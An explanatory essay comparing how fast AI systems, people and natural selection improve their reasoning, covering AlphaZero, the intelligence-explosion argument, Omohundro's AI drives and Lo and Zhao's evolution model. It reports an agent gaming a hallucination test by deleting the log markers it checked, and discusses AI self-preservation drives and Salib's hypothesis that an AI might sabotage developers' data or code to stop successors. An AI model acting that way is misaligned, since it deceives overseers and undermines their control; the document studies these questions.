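# How fast AI systems can improve their reasoning, compared with humans and evolution

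## What is being compared, and in what units

Three different processes have produced things that reason. Natural selection shaped nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years and, late in that period, human brains. People learn within a lifetime and pass on part of what they learn, so schoolchildren today can do arithmetic that most adults could not do a thousand years ago. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers have also built machines that get better at a task through practice. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether such machines can improve their reasoning, and rid it of errors, far faster than people or natural selection did.

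In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts I. J. Good's 1965 argument that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need to make, since it could take over the work of inventing, including inventing its own successors. Later writers call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved ones are better at making the next improvement. The argument is about speed, which is the amount of improvement divided by the time or other resources it took. Anyone who claims that one learner improves faster than another therefore needs to say what improved, by how much, and with what resources. The resources are the easiest part to leave out, and they can change which learner counts as faster.

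### What counts as an improvement

Rational improvement means a lasting change that gives a reasoner more accurate beliefs, choices more consistent with its goals, better methods for solving problems, or better methods for producing better problem-solvers. It helps to count these four kinds separately because a reasoner can improve in one without improving in the others.

Beliefs can be compared by their accuracy and by their calibration, which is how closely a reasoner's confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about seven in ten of them happen. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading language models of the time on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The average gap between a model's stated confidence and its success rate ranged from 12 to 40 percentage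 points, and models of similar accuracy differed threefold in calibration. Extended reasoning made calibration worse. The sample is small and newer models may behave differently, but the result is enough to show that accuracy does not guarantee good calibration.

Reasoning can also improve by making choices more consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with his original drink and less money. Removing the cycle is an improvement whatever his goals are. Problem-solving includes proofs, diagnoses and chess moves. A better method of improving brings later but wider benefits. Controlled trials, for example, let medicine drop ineffective treatments faster.

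*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) drew on established questionnaires from several fields, each with its own definition of rationality, and found a high overall level of rationality, especially in larger models. But a single overall score can rise while one component falls. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) argues that a lower error rate is enough to show that software built for one task has improved, but general-purpose software may gain in one domain and lose in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement at all.

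Rational improvement also differs from raw capability, which is whatever a system can do with all its resources. More memory or a faster processor will improve the performance of almost any program. Yampolskiy doesn't count this as recursive improvement, because the program has become no better at improving itself. To count, the program would have to engineer a faster kind of memory rather than buy more of the old kind.

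Speed of thought is also a resource, but a much faster program can still have worse judgement, as chess shows. In 2017, Google's laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that played against Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional chess programs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six, and it still won overall when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Extra thinking time does produce stronger moves, but the gain disappears when that time is taken away, so it doesn't count as a lasting change.

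### How each of the three learners changes

Natural selection requires variation, selection and inheritance. Offspring differ a little from their parents through copying errors in DNA and, in sexual species, through the reshuffling of the parents' genes. Some variants leave more offspring than others in their environment. The offspring inherit these variants, which become more common, so the mix of genes in the population changes. The evaluator (whatever determines which of several changes is better) is the number of surviving offspring. What an animal learns during its life does not enter its DNA, so it can't be passed on this way. Natural selection does not favor accuracy as such. If a false belief leads its holders to leave more children, the tendency to hold it will spread.

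A person changes as experience alters the connections between their brain cells. Pain, a teacher's corrections, lost games and the person's own second thoughts all serve as evaluators. What a person learns would be lost at death without cultural learning, the process by which people and generations pass on knowledge and methods and gradually improve them. People put part of what they know into speech, writing and tools, and other people copy some of it, alter it, and drop the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, describes this channel as a low-bandwidth bottleneck that forces people to compress what they know, with losses, and others to unpack it.

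In the early 1970s, only two chess players, Fischer and Karpov, had passed 2,700 points on the game's international rating scale. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, counts 35 on the July 2026 list. He cites computer analyses of games which suggest that the scale has not inflated and that the best players have become stronger. Brains are unlikely to have evolved much in fifty years. Gobet and Ereku (2014), in *Checkmate to deliberate practice*, point to more and better chess books, and to programs and databases that transformed training. Some of the rise may also come from having more players, since the list grew from 555 to about 560,000 and a larger pool will contain more exceptional talents.

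AI systems change at several levels, and claims about their speed often run the levels together.

The most familiar level is training, the adjustment of a model's internal numbers so that it scores better on examples or tasks. The preprint on AlphaZero by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, sets out the cycle in full. The program starts with random numbers θ in a neural network. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. The program then plays itself. At the end of a game the rules of chess supply the true result, z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

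(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast, so in this narrow domain training directly improves the accuracy of a belief. The middle term moves p, the network's first guess about a move, towards π, the preferences the program reached after looking ahead. The last term keeps the network's weights small. The evaluator is the rules of the game, which are never wrong and take little compute to apply. The result of training is passed on as a file that anyone can copy exactly.

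Looking ahead is a second level, search while answering. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulated continuations before each move. Search alone doesn't change the network, so it improves only the current move. The improvement lasts only because the network is then trained to predict the search's result immediately, and the next search starts from that better prediction.

Engineers, or the system itself, can also change the program around a model without changing the model. Klainerman cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and scores the results with programming tests. A related system, AlphaEvolve, proposes and evaluates changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying language model. Both systems pass on their changes as edited code.

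The fourth level is the research that produces the next model. Researchers, with growing help from AI systems, change the design, data and training method, and test the changes by experiment. Methods, data and code carry over to the next model, and the old model's internal numbers may too. This level is by far the slowest of the four, and it is the one Good's argument is about.

### Dividing by a cost

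The rate of improvement is the size of an improvement divided by a stated cost. Both halves of the fraction can mislead.

The Elo rating, which turns results between players into points, is an unusually good measure of the size of an improvement in chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 64 per cent. But the scale measures strength relative to a pool of opponents. Howard describes how the American player Claude Bloodgood organised events among a small group of weak fellow prisoners and by 1997 had reached second place on the national list with 2,789 points. A writer who reviewed his games estimated his true strength at 2,300 at most.

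What an improvement requires can be measured in at least five ways. Calendar time matters most to anyone who has to react to the change, such as a government or a competitor. But it doesn't separate gains from better algorithms from gains from spending more on computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a fixed result about threefold a year.

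Counting generations, or rounds of change and evaluation, works well for natural selection, since a gene can spread no faster than its carriers breed. It works less well for AI. AlphaGo Zero had clear rounds to count, because a new version of the network replaced the current one only if it won more than 55 per cent of the games between them. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped this contest and updated a single network continually, so anyone counting rounds has to choose where each one begins and ends.

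Progress can instead be measured by sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each example or experience. Howard (2018), in *The Learning Curve for Chess Skill*, prefers this unit for people because a player who seems stuck for three years may have played very few games. Counting arithmetic operations works quite well for comparing AI systems, but there is no agreed way to convert what a brain does into operations. Energy can be measured for a brain, a data centre or a population of animals, but someone must decide whether to count the energy a learner uses to keep warm.

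A rate also depends on which part of the learning curve one measures. Howard fitted the ratings of 23 players who had started very young, and found that their average rating followed 1,580 × (number of games)^0.069 almost perfectly. The formula implies that a player gains about 106 points between the 100th and 200th games, nearly six times the gain of about 18 points between the 900th and 1,000th.

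### AlphaZero and the grandmaster

Whether an AI system appears to learn faster than humans can depend on whether learning is measured in time or in games, as AlphaZero's 2017 chess training shows. The program overtook Stockfish after four hours, and DeepMind stopped the run after nine hours and 44 million games. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the first four hours at about 20 million games. *Grandmaster trends 1972-2020* (Howard, 2020) used international rating lists to track human players until they earned the grandmaster title, the highest in chess apart from world champion. The median player earned it at 25, nine years after first appearing on the list and after 512 rated games.

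| Unit of cost | AlphaZero, until it passed Stockfish | Median grandmaster, until the title | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 4 hours | 9 years | AlphaZero, about 20,000-fold |
| Games | about 20 million | 512 rated games | Grandmaster, about 39,000-fold |
| Hours of work by each chip or brain | about 20,000 | about 10,000, at three hours a day | Grandmaster, about twofold |

AlphaZero took far less calendar time than the person, but the person needed fewer games, by an even larger factor. The bottom row explains much of the difference. During its four hours, AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games in parallel and a few dozen more to adjust the network. A chip is not equivalent to a brain, and the row doesn't measure computation, but it shows that most of the advantage in calendar time came from working in parallel.

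These figures are rough, but under any reasonable correction AlphaZero still needed far more games than a human grandmaster and far less time. AlphaZero was measured against Stockfish, which was already much stronger than any human, so it must have passed grandmaster level well before the four hours were up. If it needed only a twentieth of its games to get there, that is still one million, about 2,000 times the grandmaster's 512. The human count leaves out games before the first rating, casual games, and study. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, which followed 44,213 players on Chess.com, found that deliberate practice improved ratings much more efficiently than playing did, so a count of games understates what a person puts in. Yet even a hundred unrated games for every rated one would bring the total to only about 52,000. Even exceptional people take far longer than AlphaZero did. Magnus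 Carlsen, later world champion, became a grandmaster at 13. By Gobet and Ereku's account, that was five years after he took up the game seriously, or about 11,000 times as long as four hours.

The choice of unit can change the answer even within one species. Howard finds that the median age at which chess players become grandmasters has fallen by about four years since 1972, while the median number of rated games they play before gaining the title has risen. Grandmasters are therefore learning faster than they used to if measured by age, but slower if measured by games. Part of the rise in games may only reflect easier entry to the rating list, which lets more early games count.

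The program also improved at only one game in those four hours. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The four-hour figure leaves out the decades of research behind the program, just as the grandmaster's nine years leave out the evolution of his brain and the centuries in which other people worked out the openings he learned from books.

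### Three views, and where they part

One view is that AI will improve far faster than people or evolution, because engineers can copy, speed up and edit software in ways they can't with a brain, and because the software can take over the research that improves it. A second view is that limits on learning and the increasing effort needed for each further gain will hold the rate down, however fast early progress was. A third view is that the comparison itself is misleading and a ratio of speeds settles very little, because natural selection, a child and a language model start from different places and do different jobs. For example, the model takes in vastly more words than the child, but the child has a body and an evolved brain.

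Part of the disagreement is about how fast each learner has improved so far, and choosing a unit and measuring the improvement would go a long way toward settling it. It is harder to settle whether a system can find its own mistakes without an external check. AlphaZero could use the rules of chess to determine when it had lost, but most questions have no such check, so much depends on this ability. People also disagree about whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to get. Genewein and colleagues describe two competing exponential processes, the growing help that AI gives to research and the growing effort that research requires. They warn that the difference between the two growth rates, which determines the long-run outcome, is hard to measure reliably in the early phase.

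## The view that AI will improve far faster than people or evolution

The case for very fast improvement starts from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since those activities include designing machines, it could design better machines than people can. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes Good's next claim, that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and notes that many people have since questioned it. Good's reasoning supports a first improvement but leaves open how large it would be, how long it would take, and whether the next one would be as large.

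Later writers tried to fill the gap, mostly by pointing to things one can do with a program but not with a brain or a gene. Their combined argument is as follows.

1. Computers can run a reasoning process faster than neurons can, and their owners can add more hardware.
2. Anyone who has a trained system's files can copy it exactly, and the copies can work at the same time.
3. A new version can inherit what earlier versions learned, without learning it again.
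4. An AI system can inspect and change its own design to a degree that no animal can.
5. It can choose changes for a reason, whereas natural selection has to work with whatever variants happen to arise.
6. A system improved in these ways is better at making further improvements, and each round yields enough to keep the process going.
7. Therefore AI systems will improve their reasoning far faster than people or natural selection ever have.

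Faster hardware and copying shorten the calendar time that a piece of work takes, but they don't reduce the amount of work. This is why AlphaZero could train in far less time than a grandmaster while playing far more games. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a recent case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents working at once had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A single agent would need about a century of running time for the search alone.

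MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to measure this advantage for research as a whole. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by at most 4 per cent a year, so they conclude that AI effort is growing at least 600 times faster. That figure is the ratio of the yearly growth rates, 2,400 per cent to 4 per cent. If growth is measured in doublings instead, AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort once in about 18 years, which gives a ratio of about 82. Both ratios are very large, but they differ sevenfold only because they define "times faster" differently. They also measure research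 effort rather than discoveries, and a thousand times as many researchers might not discover a thousand times as much.

The premises about inheritance and direction predate today's AI systems. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that artificial organisms would have partly conscious control over their own reproduction. This would give their evolution a Lamarckian component, meaning that they could pass on traits acquired during life, and change would be extremely rapid. According to Lo and Zhao's summary, Farmer and Belin also expected design to replace random variation as the source of new features, and control over the process to pass from people to the organisms.

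But people already do some of this. Cultural learning passes on acquired knowledge, and engineers choose their changes for reasons. So inheritance and direction separate AI from natural selection much more clearly than they separate it from human beings. People lack exact transmission and access to the workings of their own brains. Yudkowsky emphasizes the second limit. He points out that farming, science and computers all brought enormous gains, yet nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for thinking, whereas an AI could make improvements of this kind to itself.

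### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Even if all of this is true, the result could be only a burst of progress that soon levels off. Yudkowsky argues that the outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its gains to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. In a reactor, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each one leads to is called k. If k is below one, the reaction dies down. In Chicago in December 1942, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reaction down.

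Suppose a first improvement is worth 10 points and each improvement allows another one k times as large. If k is 0.5, the later gains are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If k is 1, every round adds 10. If k is 1.1, each gain is 10% larger than the one before, and the total has no ceiling. The philosopher David Chalmers, who set out his version of the argument in 2010 and replied to critics in 2012, assumes in effect that k is at least 1. In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, which holds that among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

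Two processes with the same k can grow at very different speeds, because the delay between steps also matters. A small share of the neutrons in the Chicago reactor came out late, from the decay of short-lived fission products, and the reaction needed them to keep going. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, rewriting its software might improve it within hours, while a new chip factory takes years.

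Yudkowsky lays out three positions. If k is below one, improvement fizzles out. In his example, the return on an amount of work is its natural logarithm, so a million units of work produce about 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 13.8 adds about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. If k is slightly above one, AI adds to economic growth gradually as it takes over more of the world's mental work. He attributes this view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would double at intervals of between a month and a year. If k is well above one and the delays are short, Good's intelligence explosion follows.

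His own evidence for the explosion comes from human ancestry. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take natural selection ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He rightly calls this summary incredibly oversimplified, but it still counts against the idea that better minds become exponentially harder to reach. We can't use it to estimate k, though, because natural selection improved these brains without using anything *Homo erectus* had worked out.

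MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious. They write that the first generation of AI researchers might double the performance of the next, which might then manage only a 1.5-fold gain, so progress would slow from the start. Based on past gains in software, they estimate a roughly even chance of a self-sustaining loop. They also think software has a lot of room to improve. They estimate that a lifetime of human learning uses about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and suppose that a model might need 10²⁹ to become equally capable, which would make it 100,000 times less efficient at learning than a person.

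### Why a system would remove its own inconsistencies

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gives a reason to expect an AI that can change itself to become more rational. He starts from the theory of choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. In this theory, a rational agent has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and a set of probabilities P, which represent its beliefs. For each action, the agent adds up P(outcome given the action) × U(outcome) over all outcomes. It takes the action with the highest total, watches what happens, and revises its probabilities.

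Few AI systems work like this, and Omohundro does not claim that engineers will build them to. He argues that any departure from the theory creates a vulnerability, his word for anything that uses up an agent's resources (space, time, matter or usable energy) with no benefit by the agent's own values. One example is a loop in preferences, like that of the man who kept paying to swap tea, coffee and cocoa. In Omohundro's version, a driver prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so keeps circling the bay and burning fuel.

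Inconsistent beliefs can also cause an agent to lose resources. Suppose a bettor thinks rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and also thinks a dry day is 60 per cent likely. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so he spends $1.20 to receive a dollar, whatever the weather. By the expected utility theorem, an agent with no vulnerabilities of either kind behaves as if it were maximising expected utility for some utility function and some probabilities.

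Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that goal-seeking systems will have a drive to improve themselves, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Self-improvement, which includes removing vulnerabilities, is valuable for almost any goal because it makes all of a system's later actions more effective. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalizes the idea. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis, which he returned to in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gaining resources.

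Natural selection supplies no such foresight. Omohundro tells of a male bird that found its reflection in the shiny bumper of his car, took it for a rival, and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. The bird got no offspring out of this. But its ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers, so selection had never had a chance to act on the mistake. In a habitat full of such cars, males that ignored their reflections would have left more young, and the habit would have died out. In a talk at Stanford the same autumn, Omohundro summed up the difference: "evolution only fixes the bugs that are currently being exploited." He thinks this is why people reason well in situations that were common in the human past and make systematic mistakes elsewhere. (Selection also faces limits on how much information it can build into a species per generation, which are a separate matter.)

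In the conference transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro extends the point to markets, where competitors push an agent towards rationality only where they are already taking advantage of it. But an AI that examines its own structure, he argues, can consider situations that have never arisen, and has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

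That qualifier matters because thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and an agent that wanted to be sure its beliefs were consistent across all of them could spend a long time checking. Omohundro accepts that at some point acting is worth more than further thought. By his theory, then, a well-run system would leave an inconsistency alone if finding it would take more resources than fixing it would ever save.

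### From having a reason to becoming rational

The expected utility theorem describes agents that have no vulnerabilities. It doesn't explain how an agent with vulnerabilities would remove them. To do that, a system must notice the inconsistency that makes it vulnerable, remove it without breaking something else, and judge the repair worth the resources it takes. Omohundro's argument is mainly about the last step.

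The driver can break his loop by reversing any one of his three preferences, but where he ends up depends on which one he reverses. Preferring Berkeley to Palo Alto would put him in Berkeley, preferring San Francisco to Berkeley would put him in San Francisco, and preferring Palo Alto to San Francisco would keep him in Palo Alto. Each change saves the same fuel, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another. Consistency also doesn't make beliefs accurate. Someone who thinks rain in the Sahara tomorrow is 99 per cent likely and a dry day 1 per cent likely is immune to the bookmaker's trick with the tickets, but will lose nearly every bet he makes.

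Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, divide Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They accept the weak claim because each step he describes makes the AI better at reaching its goal, but they doubt that the strong claim follows. An agent without an explicit utility function may be wary of adopting one, because the function could omit something the agent values, and a strict maximiser would later sacrifice that thing for the smallest gain in what the function includes. Agents in a group may also agree to give up some individual rationality to get along.

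Their best point is that an agent that could be exploited in theory may not be exploited much in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they rarely hand over money again and again to someone exploiting circular preferences. An AI that was as good as people at avoiding large losses would have little to gain from eliminating the small ones.

Armstrong and his colleagues also offer people as a counterexample, since few work at becoming more rational and some give up mental sharpness for pleasure. A commenter on the article replied that a maximiser would also give up a means for an end. Omohundro himself answers that people can't rewrite themselves as they please. Both answers are fair, but if people don't count as a test of the thesis, then the only general reasoners we know well can't be evidence for it either.

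Another difficulty is that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, however strange. The bird at the bumper maximised one that rewards colliding with bumpers, and we call its behaviour a mistake only because we judge it by offspring. Likewise, we can't predict anything from the claim that an AI will become rational unless someone first specifies what it is trying to achieve. Omohundro has shown that a system with a specified goal has an incentive to become more consistent, and that this incentive grows the more its inconsistencies hinder that goal. But a theorem about preferences can't establish whether the system is able to find those inconsistencies, because that depends on its abilities.

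### Why an AI might leave itself alone

A capable AI might also have a reason not to improve itself. The law professor Peter Salib takes the usual argument that advanced AI threatens people and applies it to the AI. People have grounds to fear a more capable system because its goals may conflict with theirs and they don't know how to make the goals match, which is known as the alignment problem. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI about to build a more capable successor is in the same position. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

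An AI that tries to copy its own goal into its successor may still create a rival. Salib imagines a system whose makers rewarded it for producing paper clips. If it gives its successor the same objective, and that objective counts only the clips each system makes itself, the successor becomes a stronger rival for the world's steel. Giving both systems one shared objective doesn't solve the problem, because a system can learn a goal that only correlated with the reward during training. In an experiment Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, the first paper-clip system might have learned to value bending wire, and its successor casting metal.

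According to Salib, whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor. He expects it to recognise the danger first, because most people can follow the argument, while few can advance the state of the art in AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Gans (2018) had already studied the question with economic models in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, but Salib says those models assume that the AI cannot solve alignment and can improve only by building narrower systems that specialise in gaining power.

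Omohundro anticipated part of this objection. In his 2008 talk he says a system will deliberate carefully before changing itself, because a change that subtly altered its goals could spoil its whole future. He and Salib disagree about how long this caution would last, and that probably depends on the kind of change. A faster sorting routine is unlikely to give a system new goals, but retraining might. Salib treats faster hardware as relatively low-risk, though he thinks a large enough gain in speed could still give a system new priorities.

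A more damaging reply is that the numbered argument doesn't need an AI that wants anything. People decide to build the next model, and they can use AI systems as tools to do it. Salib grants that people may continue anyway, and that his argument doesn't cover tools with no awareness of their goals. An AI would have to interfere with its developers to stop them, and he suggests that it might corrupt their data or put bugs in their code. Research agents already work on themselves when their makers tell them to. Lo and Zhao mention AIDE², which rewrites its own code and tests the results. This is only weak evidence against reluctance, since editing an agent's code is less likely to alter its goals than retraining the model inside it. But it does mean that people can supply the motive for improvement, in which case Salib's objection applies to Omohundro's argument but not to Good's.

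### A model of three speeds

Lo and Zhao express Farmer and Belin's prediction mathematically. They imagine a large population that reproduces asexually. In each generation, every member takes action a or action b, and members inherit f, their probability of choosing a. With probability p, the environment favours a, and everyone who chose a leaves the same number of offspring while everyone who chose b leaves none. Otherwise the reverse happens. Since all members face the same environment, a lineage that always makes the likelier choice dies out the first time the environment favours the other. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if f equals p.

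Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses, per generation, by having the wrong f:

R_p(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's. It is zero only when f equals p, and for small errors it grows with the square of the error. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, the regret is 0.081, so after 30 generations the lineage will typically be about eleven times smaller than a well-matched one.

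In their main simulation, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One in 10,000 members of the population already has the right behaviour, and the rest still have f at 0.4. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for it to catch up.

In the model of Darwinian evolution, no lineage can change its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage with the right behaviour outgrows the others. Most of the time is spent waiting for that lineage to become common, which takes about log(10,000)/0.081, or 114 generations. If one member in ten had started with the right behaviour, the wait would be about 28 generations. If none had, the population would never adapt, because the model leaves out mutation.

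Under Lamarckian evolution, the other members also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. Each generation closes a fixed fraction λ of the remaining gap between f and p. If λ is 0.1, 90 per cent of the gap is left after one generation, 81 per cent after two, and about 10 per cent after 22. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so after 22 generations it has fallen to about 1 per cent of its starting value.

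Agent-directed evolution adds a search step before learning. The system makes n variants of its current behaviour, and it chooses n itself. Each variant closes a random share of the gap between the current behaviour and the right one, from zero up to a maximum ρ, which Lo and Zhao set at one half. An evaluator then keeps the variant closest to the right behaviour.

Lo and Zhao averaged the results of 200,000 simulated histories. The Darwinian population needed about 145 generations to cut its regret to one per cent, the Lamarckian population needed 22, and the agent-directed population, which tried one variant each time, needed 6.2. Lo and Zhao also prove that this ranking holds for both the long-run rate and the expected time to reach a strict enough target whenever λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. Δ is 0.081 here, so learning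 has to close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation.

The condition is needed because learning weakens selection. As the maladapted members improve, the well-adapted lineage loses its advantage and stops spreading. A population that learns too slowly can therefore adapt more slowly than one that doesn't learn at all. However, this effect appears only when the target is very strict. Even with λ at 0.05, learning alone would reach the one per cent mark in about 45 generations.

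The drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from the assumption that every variant moves in the right direction and only the distance is uncertain, because with one variant the evaluator has nothing to choose between. Real edits to a program often make it worse. Choosing helps only from the second variant on, and the simulations show that this benefit is much smaller. Lo and Zhao also give a formula for the resources used, in which each generation uses one unit for learning plus a fixed amount for each variant. The last column below assumes that a variant uses as much as the learning does.

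| Variants per generation | Generations until one per cent of regret remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (Lamarckian) | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 24.6 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 42.9 |

More search always reduces the number of generations needed, though with ρ at one half no amount of search could bring it below three. The system with ten variants costs more than the one that doesn't search. If the variants run in parallel, a generation takes no longer, so someone in a hurry may still want all ten. Lo and Zhao find that a system trying to save money should search more when variants are cheap or the problem is easy, and less when it already learns well.

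Two further features limit what we can conclude about AI from the model. First, Lo and Zhao chose the values of λ, ρ and the starting share as illustrations, so the resulting comparison of 145 to 6.2 does not estimate how much faster real AI systems improve than real species. Second, λ and ρ never change, so a system in the model gets closer to the right behaviour but does not get better at improving. The ranking therefore supports the premises about inheritance and directed search but does not test reinvestment.

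### When the evaluator is wrong

The agent-directed result also assumes that the evaluator can tell which variant is closest to the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao drop this assumption and consider the case where evaluation, search and learning are all directed at the same wrong target. They prove that the agent then approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and that having more variants speeds this up. Its true regret settles at the divergence between the right behaviour and the evaluator's target instead of going to zero.

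Suppose the right value is still 0.6 but the evaluator aims at 0.8. The agent starts at 0.4, so at first it moves the right way, and its true regret falls almost to zero as it passes 0.6. It then continues to 0.8, where its true regret is 0.105, worse than the 0.081 it began with, although it has improved in every generation by the evaluator's measure. Anyone who checked the evaluator against real results early on would have found that they agreed.

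Lo and Zhao cite a similar case that happened in practice. A descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine was tested for hallucinated tool use, in which an AI reports using a tool that it never ran. It earned a perfect score by removing the log markers that the test relied on.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population because it depends on actual offspring, not on the evaluator's scores. The lineage that behaved correctly from the start grows faster than the misdirected one and eventually replaces it. This can take a long time when the evaluator is only slightly wrong, because the better lineage then has only a slight advantage. With a target of 0.7, selection needs about 100 generations to cut the population's regret a hundredfold, even after the better lineage has become common. Selection also needs a lineage that never adopted the faulty evaluator, and there would be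 none if every developer relied on the same test.

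## The view that limits on learning and rising costs will hold the rate down

In Lo and Zhao's model, every round of improvement takes the same resources and closes the same share of the remaining gap. People who expect slower progress think real improvement gets harder as it goes on. Some point to human research, where each further gain has usually taken more work than the last. Others appeal to theorems about what any learner or program can do. Most of these theorems don't involve time, and a limit that applies equally to people, natural selection and AI doesn't show which of the three is fastest.

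### A few big insights or thousands of small ones

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a transcript of a live debate from 2011.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that develops tools that help to improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself until it can undercut most of the world's industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools for building better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, apparently without having become much more productive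 even at making tools. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool takes a few large insights and "thousands of small insights", and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

He thinks the same is true of minds. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes intelligence as many tools, none of them fully general, that improve through lots of small advances. A clever new design would then help with only part of the work. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asks what could let one small project innovate faster than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can.

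Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because better tools left the engineers' brains unchanged. He also thought human reasoning had so many visible flaws that correcting them would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. His point was that a list of flaws shows there is room for improvement, but not how much work it would take to fix them.

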